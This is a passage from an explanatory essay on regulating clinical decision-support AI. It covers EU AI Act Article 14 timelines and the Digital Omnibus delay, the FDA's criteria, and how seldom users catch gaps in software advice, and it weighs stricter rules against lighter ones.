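Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under certain EU product laws and needs a third-party assessment. Those laws include the rules for medical devices and diagnostic tests. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, most AI medical devices need this assessment, including diagnostic imaging and decision-support software. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers can certify themselves may fall outside Article 14.

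Article 14 does not yet apply to these devices. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the start date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives an earlier date, 2 December 2027, for the Act's separate list of stand-alone high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage.

Even after those dates, many systems may not have to comply. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the rules will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes substantially afterwards, and that the amendment does not define "substantially". A hospital could therefore keep using a 2027 classifier for years without Article 14 applying to it.

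The rules could also change again before they take effect. The Commission can limit AI Act requirements that duplicate medical-device law. According to Taylor Wessing, the Commission has also proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI and giving the AI Act only a limited role.

### Being able to check and actually checking

To catch a missing fact from a disclosure, the software has to display the gap, the user has to read the display, and the user has to recognise that the gap matters:

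share of gaps caught = share displayed × share of those read × share of those recognised as important

Suppose, hypothetically, that the software displays 80% of important gaps, users read half of those notices, and they recognise the importance of 60% of the gaps they read about. Users would then catch 24% of the important gaps. If the software displayed every important gap but users read and recognised them at the same rates, they would still catch only 30%.

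The FDA's recommendations mainly improve the display, and Article 14's awareness requirement might lead more people to read it. Evidence from users is not encouraging for either approach. People checked references less when they had advice, and explanations often persuaded them without helping them reject errors. Awareness may not be enough, since radiographers in Rainey and colleagues' study came to distrust a poor system but its errors still misled them.

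The right to review the basis of advice is still useful. Without it, even a careful doctor could not find out that the back-pain software had never considered cancer. A few users who check may also find a fault and report it, which would protect everyone else. But independent review can't justify exempting a tool on the assumption that most users will catch its mistakes, unless someone has tested that assumption.

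The FDA notes that developers may sometimes need usability testing to show that their software meets the fourth criterion. Developers could use these tests to measure checking directly, by counting how often doctors ask for a decisive fact that is missing from a record. Asking doctors whether they understood the explanation would not measure whether they check.

Another option is to rely less on individual users. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post, describes a proposal by the researcher Ben Green to replace human oversight with institutional oversight. An institution would have to justify and evaluate an AI system, and the decision to use it would need democratic review and approval. A hospital could adapt this by testing the back-pain software on incomplete records before any doctor used it, although no test could cover every fact that might be missing.

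### The case against stricter rules

Stricter rules could keep useful tools from patients. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) predicts that the January changes will let more products reach the market without FDA review. Covington's *What FDA guidance means for the future of health software* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 rule on single recommendations thought it forced developers to offer artificial choices where clinical guidelines clearly supported one option. Some also questioned the FDA's authority. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* (2022) objected that the agency had added conditions to the third criterion that were not in the statute.

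The harm from delay can be large. Suppose a tool prevents ten serious errors a month and causes four. Delaying it for a year-long review would lead to a net 72 more errors. If the review led to a better design that caused only two errors a month, the tool would have to be used for three years to make up for the delay. But if the original tool caused 12 errors a month, the same delay would prevent a net 24 errors. Nobody can tell which situation applies without measuring what happens when people use the tool, and the exemption lets a developer sell it without first showing the FDA such evidence.

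Supporters of lighter rules can also point out that professionals already answer for their decisions. A doctor who misses a cancer may face a complaint, a lawsuit or an investigation by a licensing body, whatever the software recommended. In several examples where the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules, a professional is supposed to review, revise and finalise the output. Being responsible for the decision gives doctors a reason to check, and they can ask about things no developer listed, such as cancer treatment at another hospital.

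But a doctor can be held responsible and still not know which fact is missing, and the studies of accountability that Goddard reviewed had mixed results. A lawsuit also comes after the harm. It would be fairer to hold the doctor responsible if the developer had disclosed that the software did not consider previous cancer. Disclosing this need not delay the tool by a year. When the woman at home asks a chatbot about her chest pain, no professional has reviewed the advice or is responsible for her decision to follow it.
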